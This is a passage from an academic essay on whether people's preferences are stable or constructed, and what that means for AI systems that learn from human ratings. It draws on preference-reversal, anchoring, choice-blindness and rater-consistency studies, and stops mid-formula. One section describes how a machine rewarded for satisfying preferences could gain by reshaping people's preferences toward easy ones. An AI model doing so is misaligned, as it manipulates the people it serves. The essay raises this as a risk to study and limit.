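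His explanation is that each task directs attention to different features of a bet. Someone setting a price starts from the dollars she could win and reduces that figure to allow for the odds, but not by enough. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point and gives the odds more weight. When researchers replaced the money with prizes such as a week of free cinema, reversals fell from 41 to 24 per cent. Another team recorded what people looked at on a screen. Those who reversed spent a larger share of their time looking at the payoffs when pricing than when choosing, while the share changed little for those who didn't reverse.

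Attention can shift in the same way in choices that don't involve gambling. In one study, people considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When they had to choose, 67 per cent picked the programme that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same programmes with one number missing and filled in a value that would make the two equally attractive. Their values implied which programme each person would have picked at the original numbers, and only 4 per cent of these implied choices favoured saving more lives. An assistant that learned people's views on road safety from one of these questions would give advice that contradicts their answers to the other.

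### Attempts to make the reversals disappear

The reversals persisted when economists, who had good reason to hope the results were an accident of the laboratory, tried to discredit them. In 1979, David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws and designed experiments to discredit the finding, at least as it applied to economics. They paid people according to their answers, let them say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions in case the presence of psychologists affected people's answers. The reversals also appeared among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, where 87 per cent of those who chose the safe bet asked a higher price for the long shot.

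Lichtenstein and Slovic had themselves run a version with real payoffs. Fourteen students saw each pair of bets three times and were reminded of their earlier answers before the last round. Eleven still reversed at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic then explained the inconsistency to them. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three more did so after seeing how the inconsistency could cost them money. The other two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they really felt.

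Lichtenstein and Slovic published a transcript of an interview with one student. He had chosen the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but his final price for the long shot was 550. Lichtenstein talked him through a series of trades in which he would buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and sell that for 401. He would end up with neither bet, as at the start, but 149 points poorer. He laughed and saw the point, but he couldn't find an answer he wanted to change. Selling the long shot for 399 points felt wrong, and he knew he would not be happier playing it.

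He made the same choice every time and always asked a higher price for the long shot than for the safe bet. If preferences are dispositions to choose, he had a stable disposition for each way of asking, but no single ranking of the bets fit both.

### Prices from a social security number

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), changed what people would pay by asking an irrelevant question first. They showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, a student wrote the last two digits of her social security number as a dollar price, said whether she would buy at that price, and then stated the most she would pay. Some answers led to real purchases, so students had a reason to give their true maximum.

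Students with higher numbers offered much more. This is an anchoring effect, in which a number someone has just considered pulls their later estimates towards it.

| Last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

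Yet more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and a similar share valued the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues suggest that a person starts with a range of prices she would find acceptable, such as $5 to $30 for the average wine. If someone asks whether she would pay $25, the range doesn't determine her answer, but she gives one anyway. She then treats that answer as a precedent, so once she has agreed to pay $25 for the average wine, she has to value the rare one at more.

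An economist who saw only one student's later answers would find nothing wrong with them, because they would fit a utility function. A machine could learn that function accurately, but the answers would have fit a different function if the student had had a different social security number.

The students may not have known the products well, so Ariely and colleagues repeated the experiment with an unpleasant noise, which people heard before saying how much they would have to be paid to hear it again. Those who had first considered hearing it for a payment of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 cents for those who had considered 10 cents. People named their price in each of nine rounds, and the researchers report that experience with the noise did not reduce the effect of the anchor.

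Researchers dispute how large such effects usually are. Maniadis, Tufano and List, in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated one of the experiments and interpreted the result as a failure to replicate. In *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the research methods blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) argue that the new data were entirely consistent with the original. Another team, whom Collins quotes in *Replicating anchoring effects*, found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe the earlier results on preferences as inconsistent, although anchoring is robust for factual estimates.

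The best overall evidence comes from a meta-analysis of 53 studies. In *Anchoring in Economics*, Maniadis reports a moderate average effect, smaller than in the early experiments, and no discernible difference when people were paid for real. An irrelevant number is therefore unlikely to triple what people offer, but even a moderate effect is hard to explain if everyone already has an exact price in mind.

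### Whether the poetry is a treat or a chore

In *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2005) tested whether a question can affect whether people want something at all, as well as how much they would pay for it. Ariely told a class of students that he would be reading poetry by Walt Whitman for fifteen minutes. He asked half of them whether they would pay $2 to attend, and the other half whether they would attend if he paid them $2. The students then learned that the reading would be free. Of those who had been asked about paying, 35 per cent wanted to come, compared with 8 per cent of those who had been asked about being paid.

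The students might have taken the first question as a hint about the quality of the reading. In a later experiment, Ariely therefore read a sample aloud for a minute, and the instructions made clear that the last digit of a student's social security number decided which question she answered. The gap remained, with 49 per cent of those who had considered paying willing to attend for free, against 9 per cent of those who had considered being paid.

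About half the students asked the more favourable question still didn't want to go to the poetry reading, and 9 per cent of those asked the less favourable one still did. If the two groups were alike, and the favourable question put nobody off, then the question decided the matter for about 40 per cent of students and made no difference to the rest. The experiment had only 81 students, and Ariely and colleagues chose a poetry reading because people might plausibly see it either way. The question would have swayed few students about something clearly unpleasant, such as an hour of dental work.

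### Defending a choice one didn't make

Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, then used sleight of hand to give them the one they had not chosen and asked why they had chosen it. As Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, people noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and they gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness.

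Wu used the same method on the kind of task that supplies data for RLHF. Fifty people each read twenty pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better reply in each. After four of each person's choices, the next page presented the rejected reply as the one they had picked and asked them to justify their choice. Participants missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. One person had preferred a reply that explained how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the rejected reply, which confused Lucifer with the planet itself, he praised it as specific and accurate.

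These people may have had a preference when they chose and then forgotten which reply they picked. The page showed only one reply, without the label A or B, so they could notice the swap only by remembering which of two unfamiliar paragraphs they had just picked. People may also notice a swap and keep quiet, and 40 per cent of Wu's participants showed some awareness of the manipulation.

The reasons they gave are more informative than the missed swaps.

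| What the justification referred to | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% |
| The reply the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The reply on the page | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific, such as "good response" | 35.5% |

In about a third of cases, people who reported nothing wrong still gave reasons that fit their original choice rather than the reply in front of them, so something about that choice had lasted even though they hadn't noticed the swap. Only a fifth of the justifications addressed the content of the substituted reply. Language models sorted the justifications, with some manual checks, so the exact shares are uncertain.

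This kind of blindness would not by itself spoil the data that companies collect either, since a company records the button the person pressed and has no reason to swap the replies. Wu's better evidence that such swaps matter comes from earlier research on what people did afterwards. When experimenters misled people about which face they had chosen, the false choice affected which faces they chose later. In another study, secretly reversing people's answers about politics shifted how they intended to vote. People seem to treat what they believe they chose as information about what they like, much as Ariely's students used their first price as a precedent.

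### Raters who contradict themselves

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political question on separate occasions, their answers were often only weakly related. He concluded that many of them had no opinion and were answering anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Later work found that adding a "don't know" option to a survey can change the results substantially.

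Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that non-attitudes and constructed preferences are common in the ratings that companies use to train AI. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot replies, they found 683 pairs of scores that the same person had given to identical or nearly identical material. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of these pairs. One rater gave a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on separate occasions.

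Ghafouri and colleagues then examined the 44 conflicts in which the prompt and the reply were the same. They classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, attributed four to confusion about the task, and judged only one to be a real attitude that had not yet settled. In one of the 14 constructed preferences, a rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. The reply could seem balanced or evasive, and the score might depend on which the rater had in mind.

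These proportions don't apply to ratings in general, because the sample included only cases with conflicting scores, 44 in all. The label "non-attitude" also depends partly on the material. Ghafouri and colleagues use it when the content gives no plausible basis for a preference, so their finding that every conflict over generic content was a non-attitude largely follows from the definition. A rater may also feel the same about a greeting every time but forget how she has been using the scale.

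A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful various requests to an AI are. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that meant the same thing in different words. The same rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other in 70.8 per cent of cases, and more than 30 points apart in 16.7 per cent. One person gave a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor the maximum score of 100, and gave a reworded version 0. It's unlikely that this person was undecided about nuclear sabotage, and the technical language of the second request may have hidden its purpose.

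The inconsistency affects what a machine would learn. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the raters who contradicted themselves most, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of requests. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, so the errors, if they are errors, do not cancel out. Some of this difference may come from the scoring scale, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. A filter for consistency may therefore also favour stricter raters. An inconsistent rater's leniency may still be real, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better-trained model.

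### Preferences that people discover

Many everyday preferences are stable. People buy the same bread for years, and almost everyone knows without deliberating that they don't want a broken arm. Even in the experiments, many answers were consistent. Four fifths of the repeated ratings in PRISM were within 15 points of each other, and Ariely's students agreed almost unanimously about which wine was worth more. Lichtenstein and Slovic designed pairs of bets with nearly equal average payouts, so that a small change in emphasis can reverse which one people prefer. Such a change could not have reversed a preference for $1,000 over $10.

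Plott, whose experiments with Grether had failed to remove the reversals, later proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people have consistent preferences but don't act on them reliably in unfamiliar situations, and that they discover what they prefer when they have practice, feedback and a reason to care about the outcome. If this is right, people's first answers in a laboratory are a poor guide to their preferences. There is some evidence for the hypothesis. Slovic reports that two teams of economists eliminated preference reversals in markets where people traded repeatedly, saw the results and paid harsh penalties for inconsistency.

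People who were constructing their preferences might also become consistent under those conditions. The student who lost 149 points in Lichtenstein's imaginary trades could stop his losses by lowering one price or by changing his choice, whether or not the change matched a preference he already had. To support Plott's hypothesis, experiments would also have to show that people who start from different points converge. If experience reveals a price that a person had all along, the effect of an irrelevant anchor should fade. It didn't fade in the experiments with the noise, although listening to a scream for nine rounds is very different from buying bread for years.

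In 2008, Itamar Simonson, a consumer researcher at Stanford, defended a different kind of stability, arguing that people have inherent preferences, or dispositions to like or dislike things they may never have come across. Someone might have no idea whether she would want a pillow of medium firmness, answer a survey about it almost at random, and then sleep badly on one every night. Her answer would reveal little about her, even though her body already made it likely that the pillow wouldn't suit her.

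This is a good reason not to infer from unstable answers that nothing about a person is stable, but it uses the word "preference" more broadly than usual. The future opera lover has an inherent preference for opera in Simonson's sense, even if she now hates the thought of going. An assistant that would buy her a ticket has discovered a real fact about what she would enjoy, but not about what she wants.

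### Three readings of an inconsistent answer

Suppose Iris rates chatbot replies for a living. A user has asked whether his novel is any good, and Iris compares a frank reply with a gentle one. She sees the same pair many times, mixed in with other work, and picks the frank reply 70 per cent of the time. There are at least three ways to explain this.

She may have a fixed preference for the frank reply and make mistakes, which is the noisy-rationality account. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) offer a more careful version in *When Human Preferences Flip*. They separate a rater's inherent intention from the outside factors that flip her answer, and let the chance of a flip depend on the pair she is comparing. But they still assume that the rater has an inherent intention.

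Alternatively, she may care steadily about both honesty and kindness but weigh them differently each time. Let *w* be the weight she gives to honesty and 1 − *w* the weight for kindness. Suppose the frank reply scores 8 for honesty and 3 for kindness, and the gentle reply scores 4 and 9. The frank reply is worth 8*w* + 3(1 − *w*) = 3 + 5*w*, and the gentle one 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*. She picks the frank reply whenever *w* is above 0.6. If her last conversation was with a friend who had wasted years on false praise, *w* is probably high. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute a similar idea to the political scientist John Zaller, who thought people hold many considerations about an issue and answer from whichever ones are on their minds.

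Or she may have had no preference between the replies. Perhaps she picks whichever appears on the left, and the frank reply appeared there 70 per cent of the time.

All of these explanations are consistent with the 70 per cent figure and with the same value of β in a model of noisy rationality. Collecting more answers of the same kind would only measure the percentage more precisely, but other kinds of data could distinguish between the explanations.

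| Test | Fixed preference with random errors | Steady considerations, shifting weights | No prior preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the replies' positions | Little change | Little change | Her answer follows the position |
| Remind her of honesty or of kindness | Little change | A shift towards replies with that quality, in this pair and in others | No reliable pattern across pairs |
| Give her more time and a reason to be careful | Fewer departures from one answer | She may still waver | She may settle on an answer, but not a predictable one |
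| Start similar people with different irrelevant questions, then let them gain experience | Their answers converge | They converge if experience brings the same considerations to mind | They stay apart, each close to where they began |

The first three tests require asking the same person the same question many times, far enough apart that she doesn't just repeat her earlier answers from memory. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used training datasets rarely contain repeated ratings by the same person. It would also help to measure her related attitudes beforehand. If what Iris says about honesty in January predicts how she rates novels in June, something behind her ratings existed before she was asked for them.

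The experiments described here don't all support the same explanation. Shifting weights best explain preference reversals, because the direction of the effect is predictable and researchers have recorded the change in what people look at. Anchored prices suggest that people start with a range of prices but no specific price within it. The student who could see the poetry reading as either a treat or a chore might be weighing boredom against curiosity, or might have had no view until Ariely asked. Someone who scores the same greeting at 10 and then at 100 might have no preference about greetings, or might be careless.

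The difference matters for an AI designed to help Iris. If her answers vary because of random errors, she still has a definite preference, and averaging many answers is a sensible way to estimate it. If the weights she gives to frankness and kindness shift, the facts are about what she cares about. Those facts settle some comparisons, since a reply that is both franker and kinder will win at any weight, but they may leave others open. Thoma argues that many wants are vague in roughly this way. If Iris had no preference, averaging her answers would produce a precise estimate that didn't correspond to anything she wanted.

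### When the machine asks the questions

In the original assistance game, the robot's questions can reveal what the person wants but can't change it. Suppose an assistant that books events starts with a 0.5 probability that a student wants to go to a poetry reading, and assumes that she answers questions about her preferences correctly nine times in ten. It asks whether she would pay to attend, and then whether she would come for free. If she says yes to the free reading, the probability rises to 0.9, and if she also says yes to a shorter reading the following week, it rises to almost 0.99.

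But she may have given her second answer only to be consistent with her first. Ariely's students gave orderly answers about readings of one, three and six minutes whichever question he asked first. Students he first asked about paying offered more for longer readings, while those he first asked about being paid wanted more. If the assistant had begun by asking whether she would attend for a payment of $2, it might have become almost certain that she didn't want to go. In either case, it could predict her next answer very accurately.

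Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose treating a person's preferences as something that changes during the interaction. They write the process as

(*x*ₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁, *b*ₜ₊₁) ~ P(· | *x*ₜ, θₜ, *b*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

Here *x* is the state of the world, θ the person's preferences, *b* her beliefs, *a* what the machine does, and *m* how it presents information and asks questions. The subscript *t* marks the time. All the quantities on the right of the formula can affect the world, her preferences and her beliefs at the next step. In particular, a question the machine asks to learn θ can change θ.

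This makes preferences hard to measure, and it can also give a machine an incentive to change them. A machine rewarded for satisfying preferences may do best by encouraging ones that are easy to satisfy. Kanwal and Tran draw on a model by Carroll and colleagues in which an AI's actions can change the reward function. In that model, familiar training methods favour a person's preferences at different times. Learning from demonstrations favours what she wanted early on, RLHF favours her judgement after the interaction, and recommender systems optimised for clicks favour what she wants at that moment. The data can't determine which of these preferences should count.

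Carroll and colleagues considered a cautious rule that lets a machine act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every reward function the person might have. Doing nothing always satisfies this rule, and in realistic cases almost nothing else may. For example, someone who asks for help learning the violin may come to care about music in a way she now finds tiresome in others. A machine following the rule could hardly help her, because its help would have to be at least as good as doing nothing by both her current and her later preferences.

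Kanwal and Tran accept that machines will influence people and want to limit how they do so. One limit is that the person should endorse the course of events in retrospect, judging by the preferences she ends up with. But a machine could meet that condition by shaping those preferences, so, partly for this reason, they also want to limit how far it may change what she wants or believes. Ultimately, they want the machine to improve the person's "true experienced well-being", which includes objective flourishing as well as satisfied preferences. The machine's questions don't create this target, but the target is no longer simply a fact about what she wants.

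Doctors already face a version of this problem when they seek informed consent, which means explaining the options to a patient and letting her decide. Slovic describes an argument by the philosopher Douglas MacLean that if the patient forms her preference during the explanation, the doctor is helping to construct it and can't claim only to be supplying facts. MacLean thought doctors should play this role consciously and without dominating the patient, though he had no simple rules for it.

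The assistant with Ruth's medical file is in a similar position. It could ask in general terms whether she likes to be warned about problems, which encourages her to think as a planner, or whether there are things she would rather not be told, which encourages her to think about her peace of mind. It has to ask one of these first, but it could ask both more than once, weeks apart and in a different order, and check whether her answers depend on which came first.

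## Whether calling a choice a mistake is a value judgement

If Ruth's answers depend on which question the assistant asks first, the assistant might treat one answer as a mistake and act on the other. Any machine that infers people's wants from their choices has to do something similar, because it needs to allow for their errors. To do so, it needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasoning well. If these assumptions are value judgements, an assistance game needs views about how people ought to choose as well as facts about what they want.

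### From mistakes to values

The argument that they are value judgements has three premises:

- To call a choice a mistake is to say that it fell short of some standard.
- Neither the person's behaviour nor her psychology determines which standard applies.
- To pick a standard is to take a stand on how she ought to choose.

If these premises are true, anyone who corrects for a person's mistakes to find out what she wants makes a value judgement, and the resulting reward function is partly evaluative. The premises are more convincing for some choices than for others.

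| Choice | Why someone might call it a mistake |
|---|---|
| Marta buys ordinary coffee | She wanted decaffeinated coffee and misread the label |
| Ben bids $28 for a bottle of wine | He had just considered paying $88, the last two digits of his social security number, and would have bid $9 if they had been 12 |
| Carla makes the Allais choices, a well-known pair of choices between gambles | No utility function fits both |
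| Joe eats cake | He is on a diet |
| Elena turns down a job she has always wanted | She did it for her husband's sake and would have been happier in the job |

Calling a choice a mistake implies that it fell short of some standard, but that makes the claim evaluative only in a weak sense. If a chess player moves her rook diagonally, an onlooker can point out that she broke the rules without endorsing them, and he may think chess is a waste of time. He would be endorsing the rules if he added that she ought to have obeyed them. If two onlookers know all the same facts but disagree about whether her next move was beautiful, their verdicts probably depend on their own values.

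An assistance game can handle standards that it only has to mention, because "Joe broke his diet" is as factual as "she broke the rules". This is true even if the designer endorses the standard, since designers who disagree about whether people ought to keep to their diets can still agree about whether Joe kept to his. The serious problem would arise if judging a choice to be a mistake depended on the observer's values. Two machines could then know everything about a person and disagree about what she wants, without either making a factual error.

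### Labels, tariffs and mugs

Marta wanted decaffeinated coffee and bought a jar that she wrongly believed contained it. That is enough to make her purchase a mistake by the standard of what she was trying to do. Her psychology supplies this standard, since she would take the jar back if someone pointed out the label. Someone who thinks decaffeinated coffee is pointless can still agree that she bought the wrong jar. So two of the premises fail here: that her psychology doesn't determine the standard, and that applying it involves a view about how she ought to choose.

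This supports a common reply to the argument, that false beliefs are errors on any view. Even severe critics of correcting people's choices accept that some choices are mistakes. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss energy markets in which rival suppliers sell exactly the same product at different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. Infante and colleagues think it reasonable to call this a mistake, because we can safely assume that people would rather pay less for the same thing, and prices provide an objective ranking of the options. They see no such ranking for a choice between an apple and a chocolate bar.

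Ben's bid is harder because he has no false belief to correct. He knows that his social security number has nothing to do with wine, and he would probably agree that it shouldn't have affected his bid. So something went wrong by his own standard, but that standard doesn't determine what he should have bid instead.

Infante and colleagues raise the same difficulty about an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who had been given a mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while those who could choose between a mug and money valued it at a median of $3.12. Both groups could go home with either a mug or the money, so the gap is hard to justify. But the gap doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. A machine deciding whether to sell a student's mug for $5 would keep the mug if it used the first figure and sell it if it used the second.

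If Ben started with a range of prices he would have accepted, both $9 and $28 might lie within it. A machine that needs a single price could take the average of what he would bid after seeing many numbers. This would be a convention and needn't reflect any view about how much Ben ought to value wine. Infante and colleagues call this kind of adjustment regularisation. They compare it to fitting real people into an economic model in which every job seeker has exactly one home. Some have two homes and others have none, so researchers classify them more or less arbitrarily, without claiming to have discovered where they really live.

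The argument therefore doesn't show that picking a standard is a value judgement, because even if the facts don't determine one, the choice could be a convention. But adopting a convention isn't discovering a fact about Ben, so a machine that reported his average bid as the price he had in mind all along would be making that up.

### The Allais choices

In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais presented the statistician Leonard Savage with two choices between gambles. In a version Savage later discussed, each gamble depends on a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

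| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, because it makes them rich for certain, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, because the chances of winning are almost the same and the prize is five times as large. No utility function fits both preferences. Let winning nothing be worth 0, winning $2,500,000 be worth 1, and winning $500,000 be worth *u*. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires

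*u* > 0.1 + 0.89*u*

so *u* must be above 10/11. Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires

0.1 > 0.11*u*

so *u* must be below 10/11.

Savage had made these choices himself, even though they violated an axiom of his own theory of rational choice. Under this axiom, the sure-thing principle, tickets that pay the same in both gambles should not affect the choice between them. If we ignore tickets 12 to 100, the two choices become identical. In both, tickets 1 to 11 offer either a certain $500,000 or ten chances in eleven of $2,500,000. Savage found that he preferred the certain $500,000, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and concluded that he had "corrected an error".

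By his own standard he probably had, since he already accepted the axiom. But Infante and colleagues point out that his reflections could have gone differently. He compared his two choices with a third, and trusted his reaction to the third more. The axiom didn't require this, and he could have satisfied it just as well by keeping Gamble 4 and giving up Gamble 1.

If Carla makes the same choices without accepting the axiom, it is less clear that she has made any error. Some economists would correct her choices using a model in which people replace each probability *p* with a decision weight *w*(*p*). The Allais choices make sense in this model if

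*w*(1.00) − *w*(0.99) > *w*(0.11) − *w*(0.10)

by a large enough margin, so that moving from a 99 per cent chance to certainty feels more important than moving from 10 to 11 per cent. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose estimating the weights from a person's choices and then replacing them with the true probabilities. They have in mind a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, and who has only the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey to go by.

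Infante and colleagues ask what error Carla has made. She knows the probabilities because the experimenter has just told her, and if asked how likely ticket 1 was, she would say one per cent. She chooses as if she had false beliefs about the chances, but she doesn't have them. So even if false beliefs are always errors, that doesn't establish that she made a mistake. One would have to show that she ought to weigh chances as the axiom requires, or that she thinks she ought to.

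### Asking people whether they made a mistake

Armstrong and Mindermann cite Allais's puzzle about gambles to show that people disagree about what is rational. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, Slovic and the psychologist Amos Tversky (1974) gave 29 people choices like Allais's, showed them an argument for the opposite of their answer, and let them choose again. Some changed their minds, but the most common response was still to violate Savage's axiom.

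People can disagree about what is rational even if there is a fact about what each of them accepts. Changes of mind cast more doubt on whether there is such a fact. Someone who gives up Gamble 4 after hearing Savage's argument might have noticed that she was violating a principle she already held, or she might have adopted a new one. Her original choice was a mistake by her own standard only in the first case. If an equally good argument for Allais's side would have moved her the other way, it is hard to believe that she held either principle beforehand.

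More recent experiments ask people to state their standards in advance. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked participants which axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with payments that gave them a reason to answer truthfully. The participants then chose between lotteries and could reconsider when their choices conflicted with an axiom they had endorsed. Many wanted to follow the axioms and revised their choices to fit.

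Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that this design made the axioms look too attractive. Participants had seen them alongside nonsensical rules, and only those who endorsed an axiom and then violated it could revise. Herweg and colleagues removed the nonsensical rules and let everyone reconsider everything. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person changed her choices to fit the axiom and ended up endorsing it, and as intentional if she kept violating the axiom and ended up not endorsing it.

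About 70 per cent of the violations they could classify this way were intentional. They could also classify roughly half of the participants, of whom 24 per cent never violated an axiom, 24 per cent did so only by mistake, and 52 per cent intentionally violated at least one.

One of their examples shows why someone might reject a very appealing rule. Lottery A pays €30 with a probability of 20 per cent and €9 with a probability of 42 per cent. Lottery B is the same except that the probability of winning €9 is only 38 per cent. A seems clearly better, but in one draw out of five B pays €30 and A pays nothing, so a person who would hate to miss out like that has a reason to pick B. When earlier researchers offered these lotteries at a third of the stakes, 42 per cent of people picked B. An observer who thinks regret is a silly thing to care about may call this choice irrational, but that observer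 is objecting to what the person wants rather than to how she pursues it.

These experiments show that researchers can study mistakes by a person's own standard without deciding which axioms are correct. They also show the method's limits. Herweg and colleagues couldn't classify about half of their participants, and the two designs gave different results about what people endorse. If people's standards depend on how someone asks about them, people may sometimes construct those standards on the spot, just as they construct preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann give this as a reason not to rely simply on a person's assessment of her own rationality, and cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people judge their own values.

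### The rational agent inside Joe

Economists have argued about the same problem because they traditionally measured how well off people are by how far their preferences are satisfied. This is difficult if those preferences depend on how a shop displays its goods. Many now favour preference purification, which counts only the consistent preferences that people would have acted on without errors of reasoning. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler use it to defend "nudges", which change how people see their options without removing any. In their best-known example, the director of a cafeteria has to put either cake or fruit at the front of the counter, and customers tend to take whatever is at the front. Sunstein and Thaler want her to choose the arrangement that makes customers better off, as judged by the customers themselves.

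According to Infante and colleagues, purification treats each customer as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They object that it works only if people have a hidden capacity to form consistent preferences, and that psychologists have found no such capacity. They don't accuse economists of believing that this inner agent exists.

They ask us to imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. Joe takes whichever of cake and fruit is at the front. SuperReasoner knows everything about the pleasure of cake and the health benefits of fruit. If his reasons favour one overall, he will choose it wherever it is. If they don't, he still feels Joe's inclination towards the item at the front, and following it would break no rule of good reasoning. His choice might therefore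 depend on the display even if his reasoning is flawless. If rationality required him to rank every pair of options, he would have to invent a ranking in that case, and it would not be something Joe had wanted all along.

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions this criticism. ("Econ" is Sunstein and Thaler's name for an imaginary being who always chooses well.) He thinks we can sometimes say what Joe really prefers without assuming he has an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, these things evidently matter more to him than sweets. Joe can confirm or dispute this.

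Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) reply in *'On the Econ within'* by adding details to the story. Joe also believes that small pleasures matter and that it's possible to be too strict with oneself. In front of the mirror, he notices his waistline and regrets the cake. But if he had reached the till without enough money and had to settle for the cheaper fruit, he might have regretted missing the cake. If we asked him which of these moods represents his true self, his answer might also depend on his mood.

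Read and van Leeuwen (1998) let workers choose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, whatever time of day the snack would arrive. The time of day when they chose is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, but that doesn't tell us which choice was the mistake.

Hausman's reply works only for some versions of Joe. Suppose that as Joe picks up the cake, he still thinks fruit would be better and wishes he could stop himself. Then he holds the same standard at the counter and at the mirror, and the cake is a mistake by that standard. If he instead thinks at the counter that today's cake is worth it, and changes his mind at the mirror, he holds no single standard throughout. A machine might favour Joe's judgement at the mirror because it gives calm judgements more weight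 than hungry ones, or health more weight than pleasure. That weighting comes from the machine's designers unless Joe has a steady view about which of his moods to trust.

Defenders of purification can also appeal to coherence instead of hidden reasoning. On this version, Joe's purified preferences are those he would have if his attitudes were coherent and otherwise as close as possible to his actual ones. He intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires him to choose fruit, and intends to have cake. We can see that these attitudes are incoherent without knowing anything about the processes in his head, so this version avoids the objection that purification invents an inner agent.

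It is less successful at finding a unique answer, because Joe could become coherent by dropping either his intention to eat the cake or his intention to stay healthy. If dropping the second would also clash with his gym membership and his promises to his doctor, then facts about Joe favour keeping it. If there are no such facts, a defender might break the tie by observing that health is generally good for people. That is sensible advice for anyone trying to improve Joe's life, but it relies on a view about what is good for him rather than on what he wants.

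### Elena's sacrifice

Elena knew she would be less happy if she turned down the job, thought about it for weeks, and turned it down because she loves her husband. She had no false beliefs, and her willpower didn't fail. Only someone who judges her choice by her own happiness could call it a mistake, and that wasn't what she was aiming at.

This case is awkward for economists who purify preferences, because they usually want to measure a person's welfare. Hausman has long held that preferences can reflect concern for other people, so satisfying them need not make the person better off. Thoma notes that altruistic choices don't track a person's own interests, and confines her discussion to choices that affect only the chooser. An assistance game is supposed to learn what Elena wants, whoever benefits, rather than measure her welfare. A machine that borrowed the economists' methods without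 Thoma's restriction might treat her love as a bias and correct for it.

Elena may put her husband first only because her parents taught her to, but they may also have taught her to value honesty and hard work. A friend who discounts the first preference for that reason but keeps the others needs a view about which influences are acceptable. Elena might share that view and change her mind when she recognises where her preference came from. If she doesn't, the friend is judging her by a standard that isn't hers, and someone with other values could know just as much about Elena and reach a different verdict.

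### Better predictions and limited thought

An observer may not be able to avoid choosing a standard by adopting whichever model best predicts what a person does, because the theorem about planners and reward functions implies that many explanations predict equally well. Infante and colleagues add that good psychological explanations of choices like Joe's don't use the idea of error. To predict what he will take, a psychologist needs to know how the display affects his attention and how his attention affects the weight he gives to taste and health. Calling one pattern of attention correct would not improve the prediction.

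They suspect that the way economists build models leads them to overlook this. Economists often start with a standard model of rational choice and add terms for psychological effects, such as a special dislike of losses. This makes it easy to treat the model without the added terms as the person's true preferences, even though its success doesn't show that people reason as it describes and that something then interferes. The standard model may predict fairly well simply because nearly everyone likes larger prizes and better odds.

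A good model might still predict that Marta would return the coffee if she read the label, and that Joe would put the cake back if someone mentioned his diet. Such facts about how people would correct themselves are useful evidence if people's own standards decide what counts as a mistake.

A more ambitious reply is that many apparent errors aren't errors at all. Resource rationality is the idea that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend it as a common explanation for many biases, and as a way for a machine to narrow down the kinds of mistakes it expects. In a simple version, a person picks the method of deciding, *m*, with the highest value of

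E[U(*m*)] − C(*m*)

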